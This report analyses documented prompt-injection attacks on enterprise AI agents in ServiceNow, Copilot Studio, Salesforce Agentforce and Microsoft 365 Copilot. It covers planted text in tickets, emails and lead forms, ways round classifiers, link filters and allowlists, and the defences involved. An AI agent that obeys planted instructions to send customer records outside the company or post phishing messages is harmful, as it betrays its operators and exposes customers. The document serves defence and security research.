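AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection. The planted text takes over the agent that reads it, and that agent's request for help brings in a second agent that has the power to act. Someone who assessed only the categorising agent would find that it could do little harm. The permissions table for Northmere's assistant would not show the problem either, unless it covered every agent the assistant could call on.

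As in Cato's test, the data returns through a ticket that its author can read. But Costello's attacker already had an account that the ticket system recognised, so the result applies more directly to a malicious or compromised low-level user than to a stranger. A stranger could take the same path if the organisation turned outside emails or web forms into tickets and its agents read them.

Costello kept ServiceNow's own prompt injection protection on throughout, but it did not prevent the attack. AppOmni does not report the number of attempts, so the test does not show how often that protection works. Given more complex instructions, the agents also gave a malicious user the administrator role and, on a system with email enabled, sent record contents outside. Each outcome depended on which tools the team's agents had.

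### The dispute over "as designed"

Costello says in AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* that when he showed ServiceNow the attack, the company replied that the system was working as designed. His employer sells a product that monitors such agents. In The Hacker News (2025), he called the finding alarming precisely because it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options".

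ServiceNow has a reasonable case. The feature is meant to let specialised agents cooperate, and none of them exceeded the permissions of the administrator who started the work. The customer also controls the relevant settings. AppOmni acknowledges that these attacks succeed only when an agent's tools may run without supervision, so a customer who requires approval for every change to a record already has a defence.

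Costello responds that default settings determine what happens to customers who never look at them. He wants communication between agents to be off until an organisation turns it on. AppOmni found that ServiceNow often grouped agents into teams without users realising, and that most administrators did not know about the components that connect the agents, so it is hard to treat this arrangement as a customer's deliberate choice.

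An opt-in setting would protect only organisations that leave the feature off. For those that turn it on, Costello told AdExchanger, the only fix is to have a person approve the agents' actions, which he conceded would undercut the automation they had bought. AppOmni recommends supervising only the tools that change records or send email. It also advises customers to split agents into small teams by task, so that an agent that reads outsiders' text cannot call on one that edits unrelated records. This limits the damage but does not make the reading agent harder to fool.

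ServiceNow updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risks of communication between agents, crediting Costello and AppOmni. But the feature was still on by default when AdExchanger reported on the dispute in early 2026. ServiceNow had moved quickly to fix another of AppOmni's findings, BodySnatcher, which let an attacker impersonate an account holder using only that person's email address.

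## A customer inbox and a web form in Microsoft Copilot Studio

In the tests on Atlassian and ServiceNow, the attacks took effect only after an employee opened a ticket or started an agent on it. Agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for creating agents from plain-language instructions, can start without an employee when an email arrives or someone submits a form. Two security companies have shown that a stranger could make such agents send out customer records.

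### A copy of McKinsey's agent

In late October 2024, Microsoft released a video about an agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. McKinsey's clients sent requests to a service inbox. The agent read each one, looked up the client's earlier projects, chose a suitable consultant and emailed that person the request with the background they would need. No employee took part until the consultant received the email.

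Zenity Labs' researchers thought the design looked unsafe and built a smaller version to attack, which they describe in *AgentFlayer*. Their copy also monitored an inbox that anyone could write to. It had a file listing which representative handled each account, a tool for fetching records from Salesforce (a widely used customer database), and a tool for sending email. According to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, Zenity connected the copy to a Salesforce sandbox, a test environment kept apart from live data. MITRE ATLAS lists the exercise as AML.CS0037.

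Zenity says McKinsey had set up the original to respond to any email, but Zenity attacked only the copy, so the exercise does not show whether McKinsey's clients were ever at risk.

### Learning what the agent knows and can do

The imagined attacker started with only the inbox address. The first email instructed the agent to reply with the names of its knowledge sources, the documents it consults. The agent replied with the name of the account file. In a similar email, the attacker asked about the agent's tools, and the agent listed the email sender, the Salesforce search, and an internal tool that Copilot Studio uses to search knowledge sources.

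By this point, the replies had leaked a file name but no customer data. They had also confirmed that an AI agent was reading the inbox, that it would follow a stranger's instructions, and that it could send email outside the company. Of the five links in the attack, only the use of permissions to reach private data remained to be tested, and the attacker now knew which file and which tool to ask for.

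### Obtaining the customer records

In Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the attacker then sent an email asking for the contents of the account file. Within seconds, the agent sent the whole file to the attacker's mailbox. The file held only about ten rows, but Zenity says the agent could leak about 100 rows at a time.

The last email told the agent to fetch records with its Salesforce tool and send them to the same address. The reply contained dozens of complete customer records, as many as would fit in one message. Zenity presents this as the theft of a company's entire customer database, which overstates what it demonstrated. An attacker could presumably send more emails asking for different records, but Zenity does not describe doing so. It also does not say how many emails failed before these worked, so the exercise gives no success rate.

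Like Northmere's imaginary assistant, the agent needed only the record of the customer who had written, but it could fetch every customer's record. If ordinary software had looked up the sender's record and given the model only that one, the planted instructions could not have made the model retrieve other customers' records.

### What changes when nobody starts the agent

An employee handling the inbox would probably have been suspicious of an email asking for the full account list. In Zenity's setup, nobody read the email before the agent acted on it or the reply before it was sent. Cato's test differed in that an engineer opened the ticket.

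Removing the employee also lets the attacker work faster. A stranger who plants text in a support ticket has to wait for someone to open it with an AI tool, and may never learn why an attempt failed. Zenity's attacker got an answer in seconds and could use it to write the next email. If no answer came, the attacker could reword the email and try again, leaving only odd messages in an inbox that no employee was reading.

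Permissions also work differently. Claude used the support engineer's access in Cato's test, and the ServiceNow agents used the administrator's. An agent that starts by itself has no employee's session to use, so it acts through connections that its builder set up in advance. A builder who wants the agent to serve any customer who writes in will be tempted to give it access to every customer's data.

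Zenity advises companies to specify which addresses can trigger an agent. This suits an inbox that only colleagues or known suppliers use, but a customer-service inbox has to accept mail from strangers. In this case it would be easier to restrict whom the agent can email. The agent's job was to write to the company's own staff, so blocking email to outside addresses would have stopped all four leaks without interfering with its work, even if nobody recognised the planted text. A stranger could still have used the agent to send a misleading message to an employee.

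### Microsoft's fix and the doubts about it

Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April. The next day, Zenity found that its attack emails no longer worked. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and paid a bounty of $8,000.

Microsoft did not tell Zenity Labs exactly what it had changed. Zenity concluded from its own tests that the fix was mainly a classifier, a filter that tries to recognise planted instructions before they reach the agent. It compares this to adding one more sample to a list of known malware. An attacker can reword or translate the request, or hide it in a message about something harmless, and the filter may miss it. Zenity did not publish a new email that got past the fix, so its warning rests on reasoning about filters in general. If the classifier was the main change, then after April the agent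 could still open every customer's record and write to any address.

*Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* is a commentary from Office 365 for IT Pros for people who administer Microsoft's office software. Its author is wary of such reports because he has seen too many security companies exaggerate findings to promote themselves, but he takes this one seriously because Microsoft's security team did. Microsoft reproduced the behaviour and paid for the report, which is good evidence that the flaw was real but does not show how many companies had built agents with the same weakness.

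According to both Zenity and the commentary, the fix dealt with one attack and left the underlying problem in place. The commentary adds that administrators would probably miss a successful attack afterwards. Microsoft records what people ask Copilot and what it answers, but an administrator would have to know what to look for among a very large number of ordinary exchanges. This is a fair objection to searching for suspicious wording, but it is weaker for an agent with a narrow job, because any email from Zenity's agent to an outside address would have been a warning sign, whatever the email contained.

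Office 365 for IT Pros calls a ban on building agents an overreaction. It suggests letting a limited group build them and reviewing each agent before it goes live. A reviewer could have asked why an agent that forwards requests to colleagues was able to email strangers.

### The figure of 3,000 exposed agents

People have linked Zenity's exercise to a claim that researchers found more than 3,000 such agents exposed. Neither of Zenity's two articles on the exercise contains the figure or describes a count, and Office 365 for IT Pros doesn't mention the figure either. The claim is hard to interpret without knowing how someone arrived at the number.

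Researchers can count some kinds of agent from outside, such as chatbots on public web pages, whose addresses a scan can find. An agent that watches an inbox is much harder to detect, because the email address looks the same whether a person or an agent reads the mail. To find out, a researcher would have to write to the address. Checking whether the agent leaks data would mean attacking an organisation that had not agreed to a test.

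"Exposed" could also mean several things. It could mean that a stranger can send the agent a message, which is true of every customer-service agent, that the agent will describe its own tools, as Zenity's copy did in the first stage, or that it will disclose private records, which Zenity showed only for the copy it had built. Some public agents, like EduBot, have no private records to disclose. Without a published method, the figure does not show that a stranger could have taken customer data from 3,000 organisations.

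### ShareLeak

On 15 April 2026, Capsule Security (2026) announced ShareLeak, another way it had found into Copilot Studio. The company launched in the same announcement, with $7 million in funding and a product for controlling agents. Capsule published ShareLeak together with PipeLeak, a similar finding about Salesforce.

CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes an attack that began with a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists within an organisation. An outsider wrote instructions in an ordinary field, such as the comments box. Copilot Studio joined the comment to the agent's standing instructions, and the model treated the two alike. The agent then searched the SharePoint lists it was connected to, collected customers' names, addresses and phone numbers, and emailed them to the attacker.

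VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) adds that Capsule found no input sanitization between the form and the model. It quotes Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, who says the model becomes a "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that lets someone without its authority direct how that authority is used.

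Two safeguards failed in Capsule's test. Microsoft's safety mechanism flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent still carried it out. The data-loss prevention system, which is supposed to stop leaks of confidential information, did not flag the email. According to VentureBeat, this was because the agent sent it through Outlook, which the system treated as an authorised operation.

The two attacks on Copilot Studio compare as follows.

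| | Zenity's emails | ShareLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Customer-service inbox | Field on a SharePoint form |
| Data reached | Account file and Salesforce test records | Customer details in SharePoint lists |
| Exit | Email to the attacker | Email to the attacker |
| Reported | 21 February 2025 | Soon after Capsule found it on 24 November 2025 |
| Confirmed by Microsoft | 13 March 2025 | 5 December 2025 |
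| Fixed | 24 April 2025 | 15 January 2026 |
| Researchers' details published | July 2025 | 15 April 2026 |
| Entry in the CVE catalogue | None in Zenity's timeline | CVE-2026-21520, published 22 January 2026 |

The date of Capsule's report is uncertain. VentureBeat says Capsule discovered the flaw on 24 November, while the news site Claw Times says Capsule reported it that day. Microsoft must have had the report by 5 December, when it confirmed the problem.

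ShareLeak lends some support to Zenity's prediction that other injections would follow the April fix. Within seven months, another planted text had made a Copilot Studio agent email out customer data. This evidence is limited because Capsule used a form, whereas Zenity had used email, and Microsoft may not have applied the same filter to both.

### How Microsoft classified the flaw

Capsule called Microsoft's decision to give the flaw a CVE number "highly unusual" for a prompt injection in a platform for building agents. The number lets security teams track the flaw alongside ordinary software bugs. MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the catalogue entry that Microsoft supplied, lists Copilot Studio as a service that runs only on the vendor's side. CSO Online reports that Microsoft made the fix internally and that customers did not need to act.

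The entry classes the flaw as command injection, the same broad family as SQL injection, and gives it a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The flaw received the worst possible rating on every measure of how easy an attack is, because an attacker could strike over the internet without special conditions, an account or any action by a victim. The score is no higher because Microsoft counted only the loss of confidential data, with no damage to the data or disruption to the service. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) also lists an adjusted score of 6.5, which accounts for the official fix and the absence of proven attack code. Microsoft separately rated the flaw's severity "critical", the same rating it had given Zenity's flaw.

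Microsoft's records show no exploitation by criminals, and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded none in its assessment of 24 January 2026. CISA also judged that an attacker could automate the attack. The lack of recorded exploitation is only modestly reassuring, because the agent sent its email through an approved route without triggering the data-loss prevention system.

VentureBeat advises organisations whose agents respond to SharePoint forms to check their records from 24 November to 15 January for signs of an attack. That start date is too late, because the flaw must already have existed when Capsule found it on 24 November. An organisation would do better to search from the day it connected its agent to the form.

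### Whether data still escaped after the patch

VentureBeat's headline can easily give the impression that Microsoft's patch failed. Claw Times concluded this, reporting that the patch "did not fully prevent data exfiltration". Its evidence is VentureBeat's account, in which the safety mechanism flagged the request but the data-loss system did not trigger.

That account places both events in Capsule's testing and does not mention a repeat after 15 January. CSO Online describes the ignored warning in the same way and reports that Microsoft patched the flaw after Capsule disclosed it. VentureBeat's advice to search records only up to 15 January would make little sense if the attack had still worked after that date. CISO Whisperer's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* also treats the flaw as fixed.

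Capsule Security described ShareLeak as "patched" in its announcement. The company was launching a product meant to stop such attacks, so it had a commercial reason to mention a failed patch if it knew of one. The catalogue entry records an official fix. Neither document records whether anyone repeated the attack after the patch, so it is not certain that the patch worked. Most likely, the data escaped in the original test, before the patch, and Claw Times misunderstood the headline.

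Even if the patch works, Copilot Studio agents may still be unsafe when they read text from strangers. CSO Online does not report what Microsoft changed. If Microsoft now separates form entries from the agent's instructions more strictly, the patch may also make other attacks harder. If it added another filter, Zenity's objection to the 2025 fix applies again.

### Checking the action before it happens

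Capsule's answer to the ignored warning in its test is to check each tool call before the agent makes it, using small language models to judge whether the call fits the agent's intended task. Copilot Studio lets an outside security service approve or block tool calls in this way. Such a check could have stopped the email to the attacker even though the agent had already accepted the planted instructions.

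Elia Zaitsev, chief technology officer of the security company CrowdStrike, doubts that judging intent is the right method. He told VentureBeat that it will sometimes work but cannot always work, and he prefers to monitor what an agent does. Both companies sell the approach they recommend. A model that judges another model's intentions can also make mistakes, the same problem Zenity saw in Microsoft's classifier.

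Some of these decisions don't require judging intent. VentureBeat recommends limiting agents' outgoing email to the organisation's own domains, which would have stopped data from being emailed out in both ShareLeak and Zenity's test. The rule is harder to apply if the agent has to confirm receipt to whoever filled in the form, because an attacker who fills it in also supplies the address. In that case, ordinary software could send a fixed confirmation message, so that the model doesn't write anything sent to that address.

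## Three findings through Salesforce lead forms

Capsule announced PipeLeak alongside ShareLeak in April 2026. In PipeLeak, a stranger could use a form on a public website to reach records held in Salesforce. Noma Security had published an attack through the same kind of form, ForcedLeak, in September 2025, and Zenity published another, SalesBleed, in September 2026. Because the three attacks targeted the same product in succession, comparing them can show whether the vendor's earlier fixes made the next attack harder.

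### How a stranger's text becomes a customer record

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature creates a form that companies can put on their websites to collect sales enquiries. People can submit the form without logging in, and SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* gives conference attendees as an example of the outsiders who fill it in. Each submission goes into the company's Salesforce database as a "lead", a record of a potential customer. The form can include a description field, which holds up to 42,000 characters according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025). That is roughly 7,000 words, far more than a sales enquiry needs.

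Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with these records. A salesperson might ask an agent which of the morning's leads are worth a call. To answer, the agent has to read what the strangers wrote, and it can usually read other records as well.

A company was therefore exposed only if it used both the form and an agent that read the results. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce professionals, reports Noma's view that sales and marketing teams whose agents regularly processed outside leads had the most reason to worry. In all three findings, the planted text did nothing until an employee asked the agent about the lead. The researchers still call the attacks zero-click, which is fair because employees are meant to ask the agent about leads.

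### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

Noma reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and published it with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10, according to The Hacker News (2025). The planted text made the agent collect the email addresses of other leads and add an image to its answer, with the stolen data in the image's URL. In *ForcedLeak*, Willison calls the attack a classic case of the lethal trifecta, with an image used to send the data out.

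Salesforce already had a defence against this, a content security policy on its pages that listed the sites from which a browser could load images and other material. The browser would have blocked an image on an unknown server. The policy worked as designed, but it still listed a domain whose registration had expired, because nobody had checked whether Salesforce still owned it. Anyone could register that domain and receive whatever browsers sent there.

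Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July and had fixes in place by 8 September. Noma published on 25 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, Salesforce took back control of the expired domain and began enforcing Trusted URLs, an allowlist of web addresses, for its agents. Recovering the domain was enough to stop Noma's demonstration, and Trusted URLs added a check on the agent's own output.

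Noma blamed weak validation of context, overly permissive model behaviour, and the gap in the content security policy, as quoted in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* (Paganini, 2025). The first two causes concern how the agent came to obey a stranger's text, and the two changes deal with the third.

A Salesforce spokesperson quoted in Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* described the patches in similar terms, saying that they prevent agents' output from being sent to untrusted URLs, and called prompt injection security "a complex and evolving area". Noma advised customers to validate input strictly, run injection detection on every field that users can fill in, and sanitise data from untrusted sources, which left some of the input-side work to each company that used the form.

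Hackread also passes on advice to audit existing leads for unusual submissions. An audit can show whether someone tried the attack before the fix, but it does less to prevent the next attempt. Each planted lead specifies its own route for sending data out, so after Salesforce closed one route, an attacker could still submit a new lead that used a different one.

### PipeLeak and the agent's own email

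Capsule's researchers put instructions in a public lead form. When an internal user later asked the agent to review that lead, the agent retrieved customer data and emailed it outside the company. It used the permissions its builder had given it to look up leads and send email.

According to the account on longform.social, Capsule showed that the agent could take leads in bulk. Claw Times adds that Capsule found no cap on the volume. An agent asked to review one lead has no obvious need to fetch hundreds of others, so limiting the number of records per request would have reduced the loss without affecting the task.

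Trusted URLs could not have helped much here, because it governs web addresses in the agent's output, and the agent sent this data out by email with a permitted tool. Capsule pointed out that PipeLeak still works after the ForcedLeak fix because it uses a different channel.

The dates for this finding are less complete than for the other two. Capsule published it on 15 April 2026, but Claw Times does not say when Capsule reported the flaw or when Salesforce fixed it. By then, Salesforce had not assigned a CVE number or issued a public advisory. After VentureBeat ran its article, a Salesforce spokesperson told the outlet that the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that agents' email actions now required human confirmation by default.

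This is second-hand, and Claw Times had misread the same VentureBeat article on ShareLeak. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, also mentions a Salesforce patch, but it adds little because its summary is marked as AI-generated and probably rests on the same press reports. The quoted statement is specific enough to take seriously, but it is unclear what "remediated" involved. Salesforce might have changed the agent's instructions, added a filter for text like Capsule's, or relied on the confirmation step alone.

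### SalesBleed and the way around the link check

Zenity reported SalesBleed on 1 June 2026, less than seven weeks after that statement. Its researchers again submitted a lead through Web-to-Lead and waited for an internal user to have Agentforce process it. The agent, a ready-made one for general customer records, could query Accounts (records of the companies a business deals with) as well as Leads. In the demonstration, it took company names, deal sizes and email addresses. According to Zenity's report, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, the planted text "could have asked for anything" the agent's query tool could reach.

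The Trusted URLs check should have stopped the data from leaving, but Zenity found a way past it. Antipov (2026) explains in the Russian news report *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that the check handled some web addresses incorrectly, so the agent could return an image address that should have been removed. When the browser tried to load the image, it contacted the attacker's server. Infosecurity Magazine describes the data's exit as based on DNS, the system that computers use to look up domain names. The two descriptions are compatible, because a browser has to look up a domain name before it can fetch an image from that domain, and the lookup itself can carry information to whoever runs the domain.

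The same weakness affected Slack, Salesforce's workplace messaging service. Slack fetches content from a link to build a preview, so a link in an agent's message could send data out before anyone clicked it.

Antipov reports that Agentforce could show the employee a message saying security policy had blocked the content, even though the data had already been sent. A tester who relied on that message would have recorded a successful defence, because the evidence of the leak was on the receiving server.

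The third SalesBleed finding involved phishing rather than data theft. An agent with a standard Slack action could reply in a company's internal conversations without first asking the user or clearly showing who had prompted the message. A stranger who submitted a lead could therefore get the company's own agent to post a phishing message, which employees have more reason to trust than an email from outside.

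Salesforce fixed the problems in stages. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026), a Japanese news report, dates confirmation of the link check fix to 19 August, of the labels showing who is behind each Slack message to 20 August, and of the complete set of fixes, including a confirmation step before the agent posts, to 21 September. Infosecurity Magazine dates the first repair to 18 August and treats it as having resolved the issues. The one-day difference may only be the gap between Salesforce's fix and Zenity's check of it. The disagreement over when the issues were resolved matters more, because repairing the link check would not have stopped phishing messages in Slack, which took another month to address.

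Zenity published on 24 September, three days after the last fix. 三村 reports no CVE number for SalesBleed and no sign in public material that criminals had used it.

### Did each fix close only an exit?

| | ForcedLeak | PipeLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Noma | Capsule | Zenity |
| Entry | Web-to-Lead form | Public lead form | Web-to-Lead form |
| Permission used | Reading other leads | Reading leads in bulk, sending email | Querying leads and accounts, posting in Slack |
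| Exit | Image address on an expired domain that the allowlist still trusted | Email from the agent | Web addresses that the link check missed; also a Slack post |
| Reported | 28 July 2025 | No date in the coverage | 1 June 2026 |
| Fixed | By 8 September 2025 | Announced in April 2026 | 18 August to 21 September 2026 |
| What Salesforce changed | Recovered the domain, enforced Trusted URLs | Dealt with "the specific scenario", turned on confirmation for email | Repaired the link check, labelled Slack messages, required confirmation before posts |
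| Published | 25 September 2025 | 15 April 2026 | 24 September 2026 |

The table suggests that Salesforce blocked one route for leaking data after another while the agent kept treating the text of a record as instructions. The best evidence is that nine months after Salesforce enforced Trusted URLs, and weeks after it announced the PipeLeak fix, Zenity reported that text typed into the same kind of form still took control of an agent.

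As described, the fixes take effect after the planted text has reached the model. Trusted URLs acts on output, and 三村 calls it one layer of defence, not a function that prevents prompt injection itself. A confirmation step takes effect when the agent is about to send something, by which time the text has already influenced the model.

ForcedLeak and SalesBleed used much the same exit, an image address that carried data. Salesforce had closed it in 2025, but Zenity got through because the fix had a defect. An ordinary software bug in a sound kind of control is little evidence that exits are the wrong place to defend. A company that stopped using allowlists because one had a bug would be worse off.

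Some of the changes still left a way for data to get out. After the PipeLeak fix, the agent could still email outsiders if a person approved. Labelling Slack messages blocks nothing, but it gives readers a reason to ask a colleague about a strange message that appeared under that colleague's name. These changes affect how permissions are used or what other employees know, and they apply whatever wording an attacker chooses.

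Salesforce may also have made its agents harder to fool without making them immune. Its PipeLeak statement is broad enough to cover a change to the model's instructions or to the handling of form text. The accounts of the three attacks give no success rates, so readers can't tell whether Zenity's lead worked on the first attempt or the hundredth. The published accounts would be the same even if Noma's text had worked nine times in ten in 2025 and Zenity's only one time in ten in 2026.

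Other Salesforce work may count against this reading. *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, December 2026) presents A2X Guard, which is meant to secure commerce between agents. It may well handle hostile input as well as output. But lead forms are a different channel, and a safeguard for trade between agents does not show that Agentforce now treats a lead's description only as data.

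The reading therefore holds up to June 2026, when the injection still worked, but remains unproven for the period after 21 September. According to 三村, Zenity says its published attack chain no longer works, but a chain can fail at any step. A test like the one at Northmere could show which step failed. If the tool log showed the agent still trying to open other records, Salesforce would have blocked only the route by which data leaves. If the agent ignored the planted request over many attempts, something on the input side would have improved.

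Defences that only check data leaving the system also miss harmful changes inside the database. In August 2025, before Noma published ForcedLeak, Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury demonstrated an attack on Einstein, another of Salesforce's AI products. According to The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, the attacker planted records in the database. When a sales representative asked a routine question about recent cases, those records led the assistant to reroute customer contacts through the attacker's domains. As with the changed contact address at Northmere, the data leaves later, in ordinary correspondence. Checking links and confirming emails and Slack posts would not catch a changed contact record unless the company also required approval for changes to records.

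### What confirmation protects and what it costs

Human confirmation would have been a good defence against PipeLeak. An employee had asked the agent to review one lead and was presumably still at the screen. Almost anyone would have noticed something wrong if the agent had asked permission to email a long list of other people's details to an unknown address. Confirming emails would also add little work for the employee, because reviewing one lead seldom requires sending any.

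Confirmation would not have stopped ForcedLeak or the image route in SalesBleed. In both, the agent only displayed an answer, and the browser sent the data while loading it, so there was no email or post for anyone to approve. Confirmation and link checks therefore cover different ways data can leave, and a company needs both.

Confirmation also protects only the actions that require it. Salesforce said in April 2026 that it had turned confirmation on for email, but Zenity reported in June that a Slack action still posted without confirmation. Salesforce added the step there by September, so the safeguard spread piecemeal, as the repairs to exits had. A safer default would require approval for every action that others can see or that changes a record, until someone has reviewed the action and decided it doesn't need approval. MITRE's advice on human approval is similar.

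Requiring approval is a greater burden when nobody is waiting at the screen. Suppose a company receives 300 leads a day and its agent writes a personal reply to each. If an employee needs 20 seconds to check a reply, the approvals take 100 minutes a day. This is still less work than writing 300 replies, but the replies no longer go out at night or at weekends, and prompt answers may be the reason the company bought the agent. An employee who has approved 299 harmless replies is also likely to approve the next one without reading it closely, and one such approval is enough for the planted lead to work.

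Salesforce's plans make human approval harder to rely on. Rijo (2026), in *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats*, reports that the company introduced seven prebuilt agents in September 2026. Six were generally available, and the seventh, an outbound seller called Hunter, was in a pilot until November. An outbound seller mostly contacts people, so requiring approval for each message would reduce it to a drafting tool, but turning approval off would remove the protection that Salesforce added after PipeLeak. An agent that works toward a goal for weeks may also ask for approval after the employee has forgotten why the task began, which makes it harder to judge whether a message is part of that task. Costello conceded a similar loss of automation when he recommended human approval for ServiceNow's agents.

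Companies can keep some of that automation by requiring approval only when the model wrote the message freely or the message includes data from any record other than the lead. A fixed confirmation message, like the one suggested for Copilot Studio forms, can go out without approval. Ordinary software can make this distinction by tracking which records the agent opened, without judging whether the lead's wording looks suspicious.

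Narrower read access would further reduce the number of approvals needed, and it would also have protected the records in Zenity's Copilot Studio test. If the agent received only the lead it was assessing, none of the three attacks would have reached anyone else's records. The agent would lose some useful abilities, such as noticing that a new lead works for an existing customer, though ordinary software could do that check and give the agent a yes or no. Salesforce would still need the confirmation step in Slack, because the agent could still post a stranger's message to the whole sales team.

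## Emails read by Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT

Every employee's inbox is a public-facing service, because anyone who knows or guesses the address can write to it, at any length and on any subject. A company can shorten the description field on a lead form, or take the form down, but its employees still need email. Mail filters catch much of the malware that strangers send, but in 2024 Michael Bargury of Zenity complained in TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* that assistants had no comparable filter for planted instructions.

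Microsoft 365 Copilot and ChatGPT usually read an inbox to answer a question from its owner, unlike the Copilot Studio agents that incoming mail triggers. The question may be unrelated to a stranger's email in that inbox.

### How a stranger's email gets into an answer

When an employee asks Copilot a question, the software first searches the employee's mail and the documents they have permission to open, picks out passages that seem relevant, and adds them to the question. The model then writes its answer from the combined text. Copilot needs the search because its model wasn't trained on the company's files. Developers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

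Suppose an employee at Northmere Water asks Copilot how much parental leave the company offers. The search finds the staff handbook and also an email that a stranger sent last week, which it picks up because the email has a passage about parental leave. A stranger who can guess what employees are likely to ask can write an email that the search will find. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes how researchers prepared a planted email to match ordinary staff questions like this.

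Access controls don't keep the email out, because the employee is allowed to read both the handbook and messages addressed to them. The model therefore receives the stranger's text alongside the company's private text, even if the employee never opened the email or noticed that it arrived.

### False bank details with a believable source

In August 2024, Zenity demonstrated at Black Hat USA, a security conference, that a planted email could change Copilot's answers. When an employee asked for a supplier's bank details, Copilot gave the attacker's instead and cited a legitimate-looking file as the source. MITRE ATLAS later added the exercise as a case study, according to Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS*.

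Employees are supposed to use citations to check an assistant's answers, but many will trust a familiar file name without opening the file. ATLAS now lists "Citation Manipulation" as a subtechnique, one of several ways to make an assistant's answer look trustworthy. It covers invented citations, incorrect citations, and correct citations attached to the wrong data. An employee who opened the cited file in Zenity's exercise might have spotted the mismatch. Phoning the supplier on a known number before paying a new account, an old precaution against invoice fraud, would also have worked, without relying on Copilot.

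The harm came from misleading the employee, as in another of Bargury's examples, where Copilot led the employee to a fake Microsoft login page that an attacker could use to collect their password.

The attacker needed the employee to ask a question that the planted email anticipated. Zenity Labs' account ends with the victim transferring the money, but that step was hypothetical, and the demonstration showed only that Copilot would present the wrong details. Zenity Labs says the attack did not require a compromised account, but Fortune (2024) reports that several of Bargury's other attacks required the attacker to already have access to someone's email account.

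Zenity released a tool for testing Copilot at the same session. Bargury told TechTarget that the company was working with Microsoft to keep the tool from criminals and had deliberately made it slow to make large-scale use difficult.

### EchoLeak and the four controls it passed

In June 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, published EchoLeak, an attack in which a planted email caused Copilot to send private data to the attacker. Reddy and Gujral (2025) describe the attack in detail in *EchoLeak*, but they worked from published material and did not reproduce it, so their account does not independently confirm Aim Labs' findings.

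The assumed attacker could not use the victim's Copilot and had no access inside the company, but could send an email to an employee. The employee only had to ask Copilot a question that led it to use the email in its answer. Copilot could not send emails on its own, so the stolen text had to leave in a web address within that answer. Microsoft had four controls in place to prevent this.

The first defence was an **injection classifier**, meant to detect planted instructions in incoming content and keep them from the model. It did not flag Aim Labs' email as an attack, so Copilot processed the message like any other. Willison was not surprised, because he has a low opinion of such filters.

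**Link redaction** removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers so that an employee could not send company data to a stranger by clicking one. Microsoft's filter did not cover every way of writing a link. Bypassing these two controls gave the attacker a way to get data out, but only if the employee clicked the link.

The restriction on image loading was meant to prevent leaks that require no click, like the later one in ForcedLeak. Copilot filtered ordinary external images, but Willison reports that this filter had a gap similar to the one in link redaction.

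The last obstacle was a content security policy that, as at Salesforce, kept the browser from loading images from the attacker's server. However, the policy's list of allowed domains included a Microsoft service that could fetch content from other sites. The browser contacted only that service, which passed the request on to the attacker.

### Why four controls were not enough

Multiplying the miss rates of separate controls works better for estimating the risk of accidents than of deliberate attacks. If each of four controls missed one attack in ten, and their misses were unrelated, only one attack in 10,000 would get past all of them. But Aim Labs could look for a gap in each control separately and then design a single email that used all of them. A gap in a link filter or an allowlist also stays open until someone closes it, so an attacker who finds one can keep using it. Reddy and Gujral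 conclude that Microsoft's controls failed "under modest adversarial pressure".

Three of the four controls were also meant to block the same route for data to leave. After the classifier missed the email, nothing prevented Copilot from combining a stranger's text with confidential files and following the stranger's instructions. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating the two at retrieval, so that Copilot answers from internal sources by default and uses outside email only when the employee asks for it. They argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown senders' emails to answer questions about internal projects.

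This would make Copilot less useful, because its answer to an employee's question about a project would leave out the supplier's email announcing a delay. The employee could still ask for a summary of that email, and Copilot would not need internal files to write it, so planted instructions could expose much less data. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches introduced options to restrict the use of outside communications in some contexts, but they relied on public reports and did not test this.

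Their comparison of possible defences needs similar caution. They rate eight defences against six parts of the attack and refer at one point to results "in our tests", but they state elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so the ratings are best read as predictions. They also mark the internal-by-default rule as failing to stop the zero-click leak, which is hard to reconcile with their argument that the rule defeats EchoLeak by design.

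The employee in EchoLeak had little chance of noticing the attack, because the planted text also got Copilot to leave the email out of its answer's sources. The most the employee would have seen was something like a broken image. In Zenity's exercise, by contrast, the answer cited a source that lent it false support. An organisation that trains staff to check citations will still miss attacks like EchoLeak, where the email is not cited.

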